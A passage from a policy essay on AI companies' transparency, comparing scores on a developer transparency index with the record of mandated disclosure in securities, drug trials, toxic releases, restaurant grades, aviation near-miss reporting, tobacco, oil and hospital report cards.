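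| Closed weights | 8 | 35 | 35 |
| Frontier Model Forum members | 5 | 38 | 38 |
| Not members of the Forum | 8 | 42 | 35 |
| Signed the EU's code of practice, fully or partly | 8 | 45 | 38 |
| Did not sign | 5 | 34 | 34 |

Without IBM, only the gap between business-focused companies and the others remains large. Wan and colleagues explain this gap convincingly. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and tests. IBM advertises to such customers that its models are trustworthy, unlike some that other developers trained on pirated data. In 2024, some companies told Bommasani and colleagues that they joined the index because customers asked how transparent their products were.

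Competition can therefore encourage disclosure when customers know what to ask, but it may not be enough at the frontier. Of the four business-focused companies, only Amazon belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, and it scored just 39. One company that declined to take part in 2025 said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although those companies score highest as a group.

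Releasing weights makes little difference to the average once IBM is removed, because Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all scored low.

The five Forum members all scored in the middle, between Meta's 31 and Anthropic's 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little by standing out. They know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless got the same result on 85 of the 100 questions, and OpenAI satisfied only two that Anthropic did not. Forum members did considerably worse than other companies on the resources behind their models but slightly better on use, policies and effects. Competition would produce roughly this pattern, since a rival can learn from a training method but not from a list of forbidden uses.

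Signatories of the EU's code of practice, commitments that help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, scored 11 points higher than other companies. The code can't explain much of this gap, because it came out during scoring and penalties under the Act were still a year away. More transparent companies may have been more willing to sign. Mistral, the only one of the 13 companies headquartered in the EU, signed in full and scored 18.

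### Does the variation show that secrecy is a choice?

IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. The index team infers that industry-wide pressures neither force companies to disclose nor stop them from doing so. Stanford HAI concludes that a company's transparency depends mainly on how much the company chooses to prioritize it. If that is right, boards and legislators could obtain much more information without changing the market.

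IBM and Writer are poor evidence for this claim, because neither competes at the frontier. Writer said its models cost $7 million to $8 million, close to IBM's $10 million, while Stanford's *AI Index Report 2024* estimated that the computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million. OpenAI would learn little from IBM's training methods, so IBM loses little by publishing them. BigCode, the only developer to earn every point for resources in 2024, was not a frontier competitor either. It is an open scientific collaboration supported by Hugging Face and ServiceNow.

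Comparing frontier developers with each other is a fairer test. Their scores vary far less on the subjects where disclosure would help rivals most. On the 34 questions about resources, Google earned eight points, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI earned at most three each.

Disclosure also varies between companies on other subjects. Anthropic disclosed much more than OpenAI about how people use its models, while Google and xAI earned no points on that subject. Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed much more about risks than Google did, and xAI again earned no points. The team's inference is much stronger here, because these companies compete for many of the same customers, and competition alone can't explain why only some of them publish this information.

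Wan and colleagues anticipate part of the objection. They write that even without IBM, Midjourney and Mistral, scores on every large subject in this area range from 0% to at least 90%. Their results support this for data acquisition, where AI21 Labs scored 92%, and for compute, where Writer scored 100%. But on the size and makeup of training data, the highest score among the remaining companies is Writer's 40%. Almost every company is secretive about that subject, as we would expect from either competition or fear of lawsuits.

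The way the team collected information also exaggerates the differences between companies. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the rest, and the three lowest scorers, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, did not write theirs. On 59% of the questions about resources, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. To see how much of the gap came from the reporting method, Wan and colleagues looked at six questions about things that outsiders can find if they exist, such as released code and terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports still scored higher, with 4.6 points out of six against 3.5 for the rest. So the others probably are more secretive, but by less than the overall scores suggest.

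A company's choices also depend on its incentives. IBM may prioritize transparency because its customers pay for it. Companies differ in how much they disclose because they face different pressures or respond to them differently, and 13 companies are too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

### What happened when someone asked

Comparing a company with itself over time avoids some of these problems. When the index team first asked developers to write reports, in early 2024, no new law had taken effect and competition had not eased. Bommasani and colleagues found that all 14 participating companies still published new information. Six disclosed something new about training compute and four about energy, and the average score on compute rose from 17% to 51%.

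Much of the earlier silence was therefore avoidable. Some of the causes were mundane, such as staff misunderstanding a question. In large companies, lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives might all have to agree before the company could release a number. When an outsider asks for information and publishes the results, someone inside the company has a reason to start that process.

The request had much less effect on the leading companies. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, BigCode and its partners 32, and Amazon, which was then well behind the frontier, 29. Anthropic gained 15, Google seven, Meta six and OpenAI one. In its only new disclosure, OpenAI explained that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting machine-generated content because the tool was inaccurate. Companies with more to lose from publishing disclosed less new information, as one would expect if competition matters.

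The effect also faded, as the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM. Because taking part was optional, one company could decline by saying it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another by saying its team was too busy.

Mistral's change of strategy is evidence that competition reduces disclosure. In 2024 the team scored Mistral 7B, an open-weight model. By 2025 the company's flagship was Medium 3, a closed commercial product, and Mistral lost all 15 points it had earned for resources. Wan and colleagues connect such losses with the field's shift from research to business.

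Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro is better evidence of weak governance than of competition. Google had promised under a G7 code and again at Seoul to report its models' capabilities and limitations publicly (Fortune, 2025), but it published the card about three weeks after releasing the model. If Google had been protecting a secret from rivals, it would probably have withheld the information for longer. The more likely explanation is that nobody with authority made Google finish the card on time.

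A request may also produce little disclosure if nobody checks the answers. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a questionnaire that US state and local governments use when buying AI. Vendors answer 23 open-ended questions and must complete the form to join the coalition that runs it. The researchers analyzed 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

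Governments wanted to use the forms to assess risks, but vendors often treated them as marketing or a formality. Many answers lacked the detail officials needed about how the product worked and how the vendor had tested it. Kuehnert and colleagues attribute this to legal risk, competitive pressure, uncertainty about how readers would interpret the answers, and no reward for detail. The coalition checked mainly whether vendors had filled in every field, and nobody rejected vague answers. The study shows that competition and weak enforcement together contributed to vague disclosure, but it may not describe frontier developers because all the vendors interviewed had 200 employees or fewer.

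### Could the secrecy be efficient?

Defenders of secrecy can accept most of these facts and still deny that anything has failed. In their view, developers withhold information because publishing it would discourage research or help dangerous people, and the public benefits from their secrecy.

The investment argument is that secrecy lets developers recover the cost of finding better training methods. Suppose a method costs $100 million to find and earns its developer $30 million for each month before rivals copy it. With a six-month lead from secrecy, it earns $180 million and is worth looking for. If a law makes the developer publish the method and rivals copy it in two months, it earns only $60 million, so nobody pays to find it, and rivals and customers lose the benefit too. Patents offer little protection, because a company can't easily find out whether a competitor is using its method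 inside a private data center.

Secrecy may also give developers more time for safety work. If the leading developers are more careful than the rest, a longer lead lets them test a model for an extra month without falling behind. Publishing their methods can't be undone, and it would help less careful developers, including some in countries where the disclosure law doesn't apply.

The index may also make companies look more secretive than they are, because it counts only what they tell the public. Some companies told Bommasani and colleagues that they were much more open with their customers. If hospitals and banks can get the test results they need under a confidentiality agreement, a low public score doesn't prove that the market has failed.

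Finally, facts that are harmless on their own can reveal a company's methods when combined, as in Google's argument about compute. A legislator who considers each fact separately might require disclosure of them all and unintentionally expose a method. Companies know their own methods and are better placed to see the danger.

These arguments are convincing for training techniques and ways of attacking computer systems. They are much less convincing for energy totals, usage data or a late model card, which reveal little that a competitor could copy. Private disclosure also doesn't help people who aren't customers, such as an author whose books a company used or a neighbor of a data center.

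Companies are also poorly placed to judge how much secrecy is good for society, because even a developer that honestly estimates its own losses from publishing has little reason to count the benefit to outsiders. The efficient amount of secrecy is probably well above zero and below what frontier developers now practice, but nobody has measured how much investment disclosure would discourage or how much the public would gain from it.

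The remedy therefore depends on which explanation fits the information in question.

| Diagnosis | Information it fits best | Remedy it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Competition punishes a developer that publishes alone | Training compute, total cost | A rule that binds all competitors, with rounded or delayed figures |
| Nobody with authority demands the information or checks it | Use, energy totals, late model cards | Legal duties with deadlines, inspectors and penalties; boards that approve reports before launch |
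| Developers fear copyright and liability suits | Data sources, known risks | Clearer copyright law and a duty on all developers to name their main sources |
| Companies have no common way to measure | Energy, water, use across products | A standard method, followed by a duty to report |
| Secrecy benefits society | Attack methods, detailed training techniques | No publication; confidential reports where a regulator or defender needs the information |

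## What happened when other industries were made to disclose?

Companies have usually disclosed more when laws required it, at least when those laws were enforced. Showing that the information protected people is much harder, and later research has cast doubt on some of the best-known success stories. The longest record comes from the United States, where governments began to regulate company accounts after the stock market crash of 1929 and later extended disclosure rules to medicines, toxic chemicals and restaurants.

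### Company accounts

Until 1934 no federal law made American companies publish regular accounts. States had securities laws, but a company could move its legal home to a more lenient state. In July 1933 the New York Stock Exchange began to require audited accounts from newly listed companies, but companies already listed kept their existing listing terms, as Binz and Graham (2022) explain in *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings*.

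Congress passed two laws in response to the crash. The Securities Act of 1933 requires companies to describe new shares in detail before selling them to the public. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and requires companies on national exchanges to file public, audited accounts with it. The laws addressed a market failure, because managers know far more about a company than the people buying its shares. They also addressed a governance failure, because the states and the exchange could have demanded good accounts but had not done so effectively.

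Thirty years later, Stigler (1964) asked in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* whether investors had gained anything. He measured how large new issues of industrial shares, from before and after the SEC's creation, performed relative to the market over their first five years. A figure of 100 means the new shares kept pace with the market.

| Years after issue | Shares issued in 1923–28 | Shares issued in 1949–55 |
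|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.9 | 81.6 |
| 2 | 65.1 | 73.3 |
| 3 | 56.2 | 72.6 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 71.9 |
| 5 | 58.5 | 69.6 |

In both periods, buyers lost almost a fifth of their money relative to the market in the first year. After that, the later shares did better than the earlier ones, but the difference was statistically significant only in the third and fourth years. Stigler thought the first year mattered most, and he suspected that the earlier shares did worse mainly because a third of them dated from 1928, just before the Depression. He concluded that investors in the 1950s had done little better than those in the 1920s.

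But the results also varied much less. Their standard deviation after one year fell from 43.7 to 23.9, so buyers of the later shares had fewer very good or very bad surprises. Stigler's explanation was that the SEC had kept young companies out of the market. Companies less than three years old made 38 of the 53 common stock issues in 1923–27, but only six of 26 in 1949–54.

The legal scholar Joel Seligman prefers the explanation Irwin Friend and Edward Herman gave at the time, that better-informed buyers make fewer big mistakes and are less willing to buy a start-up's shares once they can see how risky it is. Seligman also objects that Stigler didn't match shares by how strongly they react to market swings and ignored dividends, though Stigler had argued that dividends probably favored the 1920s. After both sides corrected errors in the data, the later shares did better in all five years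 by Friend and Herman's count and in four by Stigler's. The test still can't show how many good young companies failed to raise money because of the law.

In 1973 another economist, George Benston, compared companies that had published their sales before the 1934 Act with companies that had not. He found no sign in share prices that the Act had helped investors. Sommer (1973), an SEC commissioner, defended mandatory disclosure in reply in *Required Disclosure in the Stock Market*. Before the Act, 38% of companies on the New York Stock Exchange had not disclosed their sales and 54% had not disclosed their cost of goods sold. Investors have known a company's profit for weeks by the time it files its annual report, so the filing hardly moves the share price. In Sommer's view, the report is still useful because companies are more careful about what they announce earlier if they must soon file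 audited figures and can be liable for them.

Sommer's best example is a Penn Central bond issue. A lawyer for the underwriters insisted on full disclosure in the offering document, and the company had to cancel the issue. The railroad later collapsed. Benston's price data could not have captured the money that investors kept because the bonds were never sold.

A deeper weakness of his test was that it looked at average prices, which can stay the same even when disclosure makes individual prices more accurate. Suppose investors value two secretive companies at $50 a share each, and disclosures required by a new law show that one is worth $60 and the other $40. A study of average prices would find no effect, even though investors no longer overpay for one company and undervalue the other.

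Binz and Graham avoid this problem by separating good news from bad. They looked at share prices in the three days around each earnings announcement. After the 1934 Act, investors reacted more strongly to a given piece of earnings news, and the increase was larger for companies that had previously withheld their sales figures. It was also larger in industries and states where the SEC enforced the law more actively. Companies were slow to comply with the rule on sales figures, but investors reacted more strongly straight away. Binz and Graham therefore think that other parts of the Act, such as enforcement, mattered more than the sales figures.

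They can't say whether the Act was worth its cost. They cite an estimate that complying with SEC rules directly cost companies $1 billion in 1980, about half of what companies spent that year on voluntarily sending information to investors. Nobody has a good estimate of the proprietary cost.

In 1964 Congress extended the same duties to large companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges. Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen found in 2006 that shares in the most affected companies had gained between 11.5% and 22.1% by the time the law took effect, relative to similar companies that already had to disclose. The shares also gained about 3.5% in the weeks around when the companies announced that they had begun to comply. Some of these gains may have come at the expense of insiders, who could no longer exploit the company as easily.

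Battalio, Hatch and Loughran (2011) dispute this result in *Who benefited from the disclosure mandates of the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments?* Before the 1964 law, a company took on new disclosure duties when it moved to the New York Stock Exchange, but afterwards it already had those duties before it moved. If investors valued the duties, the announcement of a move should have raised the share price more before 1964 than after, but they found no significant difference. Most of the companies in the earlier studies were also giving investors financial information before the law required it, so the law is a poor test of what happens when a secretive company has to start publishing.

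Sommer also describes what happened when companies could choose. In 1969 the SEC proposed that companies with several lines of business report the results of each one. Opponents said that more and more companies were doing so voluntarily, but the SEC adopted the rule for companies' filings with the agency. A later survey found that of 70 companies that gave the breakdown in those filings, only 45 also gave one in their annual reports to shareholders, and only 33 gave similar breakdowns in both. The companies that left the breakdown out of their annual reports had already published it in their SEC filings, so they can't have been protecting it from rivals.

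### Clinical trials of medicines

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. For decades, companies did not have to publish these results in the journals that doctors read. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared what the FDA and the journals reported about 12 antidepressants.

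The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and all but one of those appeared in a journal. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in a form that made the drug look effective, and only three appeared with a conclusion that matched the FDA's. A reader of the journals would have thought 94% of the trials were positive, when the FDA had judged only 51% positive.

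The drugs looked 32% more effective in the journals than in the full results. The share of trials missing from the journals varied greatly by drug. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* notes that no fluoxetine (Prozac) trials were missing, but two-thirds of bupropion trials were. Turner and his co-authors couldn't tell whether companies had held back the missing papers or journals had rejected them.

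Each drug still did better than a placebo, as Psychiatric News pointed out, so the FDA had not approved useless medicines. But a doctor weighing a drug's side effects against its benefits would have overestimated the benefits. The FDA had the full results, which protected patients from a bad approval but did little to help doctors choose treatments. The market failed because the seller knew more than the doctor or patient, and governance failed because the regulator had the evidence but no rule ensured that doctors and patients received it.

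In 2005 the leading medical journals said they would publish only trials that researchers had entered in a public registry, which makes it harder to hide a trial that fails. In 2007 Congress required sponsors to register most trials of drugs and devices and to post a summary of the results. Sponsors must now register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and report the results within a year of completing it. Those that don't can be fined up to $10,000 a day.

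*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) covers the 142 trials supporting 37 neurological and psychiatric drugs that the FDA approved between 2005 and 2014.

| | 101 trials before the law | 41 trials under the law |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 64% | 100% |
| Results in the public registry | 10% | 100% |
| Appeared in a journal | 90% | 100% |
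| Chance of a positive trial appearing, relative to other trials | 1.52 times | Equal |
| Chance of a positive trial appearing without a misleading conclusion, relative to other trials | 2.47 times | 1.20 times, which could be chance |

These improvements are large, but the law may not be the only cause. The journals' policy also encouraged registration, and drug companies had received a lot of bad publicity about hidden trials.

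Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the 2008 study with 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials but only seven of the 15 negative ones (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs on a slightly different count). They exaggerated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05 standard deviations of patients' scores, down from 0.10 for the older drugs. Because the newer drugs were also less effective, the proportional exaggeration fell by less, from 32% to about 21%. Registration may not explain the whole improvement, because the typical newer trial had three times as many patients and large trials are harder to hide or forget.

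The list of trials suggests that registration helped. Journals published the results of all 22 trials with a registry number, though one article made two negative trials look positive. Six of the eight trials without a number went unpublished, including five failed trials of vilazodone. The trials without numbers were probably older on average, so other changes over time may account for part of this difference.

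Compliance looks much worse outside approved drugs. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked every trial whose results were due under the law. Of 4,209 trials, 1,722 (41%) had reported on time and 1,523 (36%) had not reported at all by September 2019, according to Health Exec's *More than half of clinical studies fail to post results*. The rate had not improved since July 2018. Companies complied more often than universities and hospitals, and large sponsors more often than small ones. Trials sponsored by the US government were the most likely to break the law, according to The Lancet's *Fewer than half of US clinical trials have complied with the law* (2020).

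The two studies measured different things. Zou and colleagues looked only at trials that companies had used to win drug approval, which the FDA was already examining closely, and counted results even if they arrived late. DeVito and colleagues included trials by universities, which often have no product awaiting approval and no department that deals with regulators.

DeVito and colleagues blame the poor compliance on a lack of enforcement. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. The agencies had also applied the law too narrowly. A federal court ruled in February 2020 that the reporting duty extended to trials conducted between 2007 and 2017, as *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* explains. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues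 (2026) see the same lack of enforcement in rules on AI training data.

Reporting can be even worse where no law requires it. The same study found that 30 leading British universities had 1,468 completed trials in the American registry without results, and US law covered only four of those trials. International guidelines recommended publishing results for the rest, but no law required it.

Even when sponsors report a trial's results, the registry entry and the journal article may differ. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared registry entries with articles in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of late-stage trials. Some of these may be trivial, but nobody could have found any of them without a compulsory registry.

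### Toxic chemicals

In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The following August, a leak from another Union Carbide plant, in West Virginia, injured more than a hundred people. Americans who lived near chemical plants had no easy way to find out what those plants released. In 1986, Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, which requires larger factories to report each year how much of each of several hundred listed chemicals they release into the air, water and soil. The EPA publishes the figures for each factory.

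The inventory addressed both an externality and a governance failure. Regulators controlled some pollutants under separate laws, but no federal agency had asked factories to report their total pollution in a form that neighbors could read.

Some companies responded before the public had seen any national figures. In 1988 Monsanto's chief executive promised to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90% in about four years. The economist James Hamilton found in 1995 that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in share value on the day the EPA released the first figures, in June 1989. The loss was small for a large listed company, but it shows that the information was new even to professional investors. Hamilton also found that journalists wrote more about companies with higher figures.

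In a 1997 study, Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the 40 companies whose share prices fell most when the EPA published their emissions figures later cut their reported emissions by more than others in their industries. Investors may have cared less about people living nearby than about the lawsuits, cleanup costs and new regulations that high figures could bring. If so, disclosure puts pressure on companies through their share prices only where courts or regulators can make polluters pay.

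Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half over the next decade. It is unclear how much of that fall was real. Companies may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a new formula can reduce the reported total without any change at the factory. In 2006 Hamilton and Scott de Marchi compared the inventory with readings from the EPA's air monitors. Large reported reductions did not always match reductions in the air. The pattern of digits in companies' reports on lead and nitric acid also suggested that some figures were inaccurate.

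Reporting thresholds can also make releases appear to fall more than they did. Suppose a factory must report if it uses more than 10,000 pounds of a solvent. One year it uses 10,500 pounds and reports releasing 8,000. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds, releases 7,500 and reports nothing. Its reported releases have fallen by 100%, but its actual releases have fallen by only about 6%. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that this effect could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

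During the same years, Congress tightened the Clean Air Act (in 1990) and the EPA ran a separate program that asked companies to voluntarily cut emissions of 17 important chemicals. Because the inventory covered the whole country at once, researchers can't compare the factories in it with similar American factories outside it. There is good evidence that publication embarrassed companies, but whether it made the air cleaner is much less certain.

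### Restaurant hygiene grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. County inspectors already scored restaurants for hygiene, but customers rarely saw the scores. From January 1998 the county gave each restaurant a letter-grade card to display near the entrance: A for a score of at least 90, B for 80 to 89 and C for 70 to 79. The cards mainly remedied information asymmetry. The governance failure was easy to correct because the county already had the scores and only had to put them where customers would see them.

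In an influential 2003 study of the cards, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose and that customers paid attention to the grades. Revenue increased by about 6% at restaurants that got an A and fell slightly at those that got a C. They also compared hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles with admissions elsewhere in California, and concluded that the cards had reduced admissions in Los Angeles by 20%. Supporters of disclosure laws often cite this figure because few other studies have linked a disclosure rule directly to better health.

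Later analysis did not support the 20% figure. In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reported that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced the cards. Illness there was therefore unusually high when the study began and would have fallen without them. If an outbreak raises yearly admissions from 100 to 125, for example, a return to 100 looks like a 20% improvement. The researchers applied the same method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, and found the same apparent benefit. With better data on hospital admissions and reported infections, they found no good evidence that the cards had reduced illness.

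Higher inspection scores don't necessarily mean cleaner kitchens, either. A restaurant needs 90 points for an A, so an inspector who gives it 89 can expect an argument. Jin and Leslie noticed an unusual number of restaurants with exactly 90 points after grade cards were introduced. Grading can also become so generous that an A gives customers almost no information. In an earlier study of several American cities and counties, Ho showed that almost every restaurant in San Diego earned an A.

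The reanalysis doesn't contradict the finding that customers respond to a simple grade in the window. It shows how easily a plausible explanation can lead people to mistake a coincidence for an effect, even in a careful study with a comparison group. Most of the evidence on other disclosure laws is weaker than that study's.

### Near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

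The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by asking pilots and controllers to report their near misses. Few wanted to confess a mistake to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details, alerts the FAA and the industry to hazards, and publishes the reports in a database. The FAA waives the penalty for pilots who break its rules unintentionally and report the event within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

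Unlike the other rules, this one leaves disclosure voluntary but makes it safer than silence for the person who made the mistake. It also lets outsiders read about the hazard without learning who was involved. Airlines have a separate legal duty to report accidents and certain serious incidents.

The arrangement dealt with a market failure, because a warning that United pays to produce is just as useful to TWA. It also dealt with an unusual governance failure, in which the regulator's power to punish discouraged people from telling it what it needed to know. The regulator solved this problem by giving up some of that power.

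NASA has received more than two million reports, and safety specialists in medicine and the railroads have copied the system, but its effect on accidents is hard to measure. Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but better engines, simulators and collision-warning equipment arrived in the same decades, and the program covered the whole country from the start, which left no region without it for comparison. The number of reports doesn't measure danger either, because it rises both when pilots make more mistakes and when they trust the system more. The best evidence for the program is the many specific hazards, such as confusing charts and runway markings, that were corrected after pilots reported them.

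Everyone involved in airline safety also has a strong reason to cooperate. A pilot who reports a near miss might have died in it, and a crash scares passengers away from every airline. Whether AI companies would report their own incidents on similar terms depends on how much they fear the same harms.

### Tobacco and oil companies

Bommasani and colleagues use the tobacco and oil industries to show what companies can do with evidence of harm if nobody makes them disclose it. They stress that they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives, and note that many have called for transparency and published safety frameworks.

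Independent researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s, and a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found that smokers had a 52% higher death rate. The tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger, but one tobacco executive explained that "doubt is our product." In public, the companies emphasized uncertainty and paid for research organizations that would call for more studies.

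Federal law first required disclosure in 1966, in the form of one line on each cigarette pack saying that smoking may be hazardous to health. The companies had lobbied for this mild wording and against stronger warnings, such as the skull and crossbones proposed in a South Dakota bill. The warning disclosed much less than the manufacturers knew, and federal law prevented states from requiring more.

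Lawsuits eventually brought the evidence out. In 1998 the four largest tobacco companies reached a settlement with 52 state and territorial attorneys general that cost them between $200 billion and $240 billion over the first 25 years. The companies also had to open their files, and a University of California archive now holds more than 14 million of the industry's documents. The settlement came more than 40 years after the first strong studies, which was too late to help many smokers.

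The market had failed in two ways, because smokers knew less than the manufacturers and because smoke also harmed people who had not bought cigarettes. Governance had failed too, since legislators accepted a warning that the industry preferred. But the public did have some of the important facts, because the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964 without access to the companies' files. Those files would also have proved that the companies privately agreed, making their campaign to cast doubt on the link much harder to sustain.

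The oil companies also learned of a danger early. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main association, warned that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. ExxonMobil's scientists later made projections of global warming, and between 63% and 83% of them proved accurate. In public, the company described such projections as uncertain or speculative. In 1980, the Institute published a booklet that played down the climate risk of expanding fossil fuel production, six months after a Stanford engineer had warned the Institute's task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

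Climate change is a very large externality, and many of the people it will harm are not yet born. Bommasani and colleagues also see a failure of governance. They argue that independent assessment of fossil fuel companies' research could have given policymakers the evidence to act sooner.

That is plausible for the tobacco companies' secret research, but less so for the oil companies'. Exxon's scientists published some of their climate work in academic journals, and in 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences predicted about as much warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide as scientists expect today. So governments had most of the evidence they needed. A duty to publish internal research would have made it harder for Exxon to call the science speculative, but it would not have made voters or legislators willing to pay more for energy.

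## When does compulsory disclosure fail, and is AI different?

Disclosure laws can fail even when companies obey them, because someone still has to read the information and act on it. The best-known critics of these laws, the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, think the method itself is at fault. But most of their evidence comes from contracts, loans and medical consent forms, whose readers are ordinary people, while the most useful readers of an AI developer's reports are often experts.

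### The case against disclosure

For *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), Ben-Shahar and Schneider searched the statutes of California, Illinois and Michigan and found several hundred that require someone to give standard information to a person facing a choice. They then reviewed research on whether people use this information.

Most people don't read mandatory disclosures. In one study, roughly one online shopper in 1,000 looked at the contract terms before agreeing to them, and the typical reader spent 29 seconds on pages that averaged over 2,000 words. One company's software license offered $1,000 to any user who responded, and the first response came after four months and 3,000 downloads. Even people who receive a careful explanation often don't understand it. Patients questioned immediately after doctors had explained a treatment could commonly answer only a third to a half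 of simple questions about it.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider attribute the failures to the number of steps that must all succeed. Legislators must choose the right facts, companies must report them properly, and readers must find, understand and use them. If there were six such steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, disclosure would work only 26% of the time. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good."

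*Defending Disclosure*, a reply in The Regulatory Review, objects that they overreach and ignore many cases in which disclosure seems to work. They do call nutrition labels relatively successful, but add that people who cut down on one fatty food tend to eat more of another.

Their argument is also narrower than Ben-Shahar's conclusion suggests. It concerns standard information given to a person making a choice, where each customer who doesn't read the contract goes unprotected. A public safety report can work with very few readers. If 10,000 people open it and only ten read it carefully, one of those ten may be a journalist or a rival's engineer who can explain it to everyone else.

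### When users act and companies notice

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) try to explain in *Full Disclosure* why some disclosure laws work and others don't. In their view, a law succeeds when the information changes people's decisions, and companies notice and improve in response. People use information if it helps them get something they want, reaches them when and where they decide, and is easy to understand. Companies respond if people's reactions affect their profits or reputation and the companies can tell what caused those reactions.

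They rated eight American policies on both halves of this process.

| What companies or hospitals disclose | Use in readers' decisions | Use in disclosers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | High, with help from analysts and brokers | High |
| Restaurant hygiene grades | High | High |
| Mortgage lending by race and area | Moderate to high, through community groups | High during mergers, otherwise low |
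| Nutrition labels | High for some shoppers, low for others | Moderate |
| Death rates after heart surgery | Low | Moderate |
| Toxic releases | Low | Low to moderate |
| Chemical hazards at work | Low for workers | Low to moderate |
| Planned plant closures | Low | Low |

Companies give notice of a plant closure 60 days ahead, when they have already decided to close it. Workers understood only about 60% of the information in data sheets on workplace chemicals, and many couldn't easily change jobs anyway. Mortgage applicants rarely looked at lending data, but community groups used it to press banks that needed approval for a merger.

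The three made these judgments after studying how the policies had turned out, so the ratings can't independently confirm the theory. One of their two best cases, restaurant grades, is also weaker than it seemed in 2007, because later research did not confirm that the grades had reduced illness. The theory is mainly useful as a checklist for legislators before they pass a law: who will use the information, for which decision, and why the company would care.

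### The hospital report cards

Companies sometimes respond to disclosure in harmful ways. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. The adjustment could cover only what was in the records, and surgeons could see more about their patients than the records showed.

Suppose a hospital operates on 80 fairly healthy patients, who each have a 2% chance of dying, and 20 very ill ones, who each have a 10% chance. Its expected death rate is 3.6%. If it turns away ten of the very ill patients, its expected rate falls to 2.9%, although its surgeons are no better. If those ten then each have a 15% chance of dying, expected deaths among the original 100 patients rise from 3.6 to 4.1.

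In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002) looked for this effect among elderly US patients from 1987 to 1994. They compared bypass patients with everyone admitted for a heart attack, because hospitals have little choice about whom to admit in an emergency. After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states became 2.4% to 5.3% healthier relative to those elsewhere, judging by their hospital use in the year before surgery, but heart attack patients did not.

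Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, from a base of 5.5%. Deaths in this group rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis, but the change in the other version could have been due to chance. Healthier patients had more bypass operations without clearly benefiting, and hospital spending rose.

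Earlier studies of New York, which found that the report cards greatly improved care, looked only at patients who had the operation. When Dranove and colleagues did the same, they also found that the death rate fell, by about one percentage point, which they attribute to surgeons choosing healthier patients. In a separate survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

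One good effect of the report cards was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals. The study's conclusion is also limited to the short run, since hospitals might have improved later.

An AI developer could improve a published safety score in much the same way, by training its model on questions similar to the test's or by dropping tests the model fails. Requiring developers to report every test they run, and letting outsiders choose some of the tests, would make this harder. Regulators should also compare the scores with what happens when the models are used, just as the researchers had to look beyond the patients who had surgery.

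### Three gaps in rules on training data

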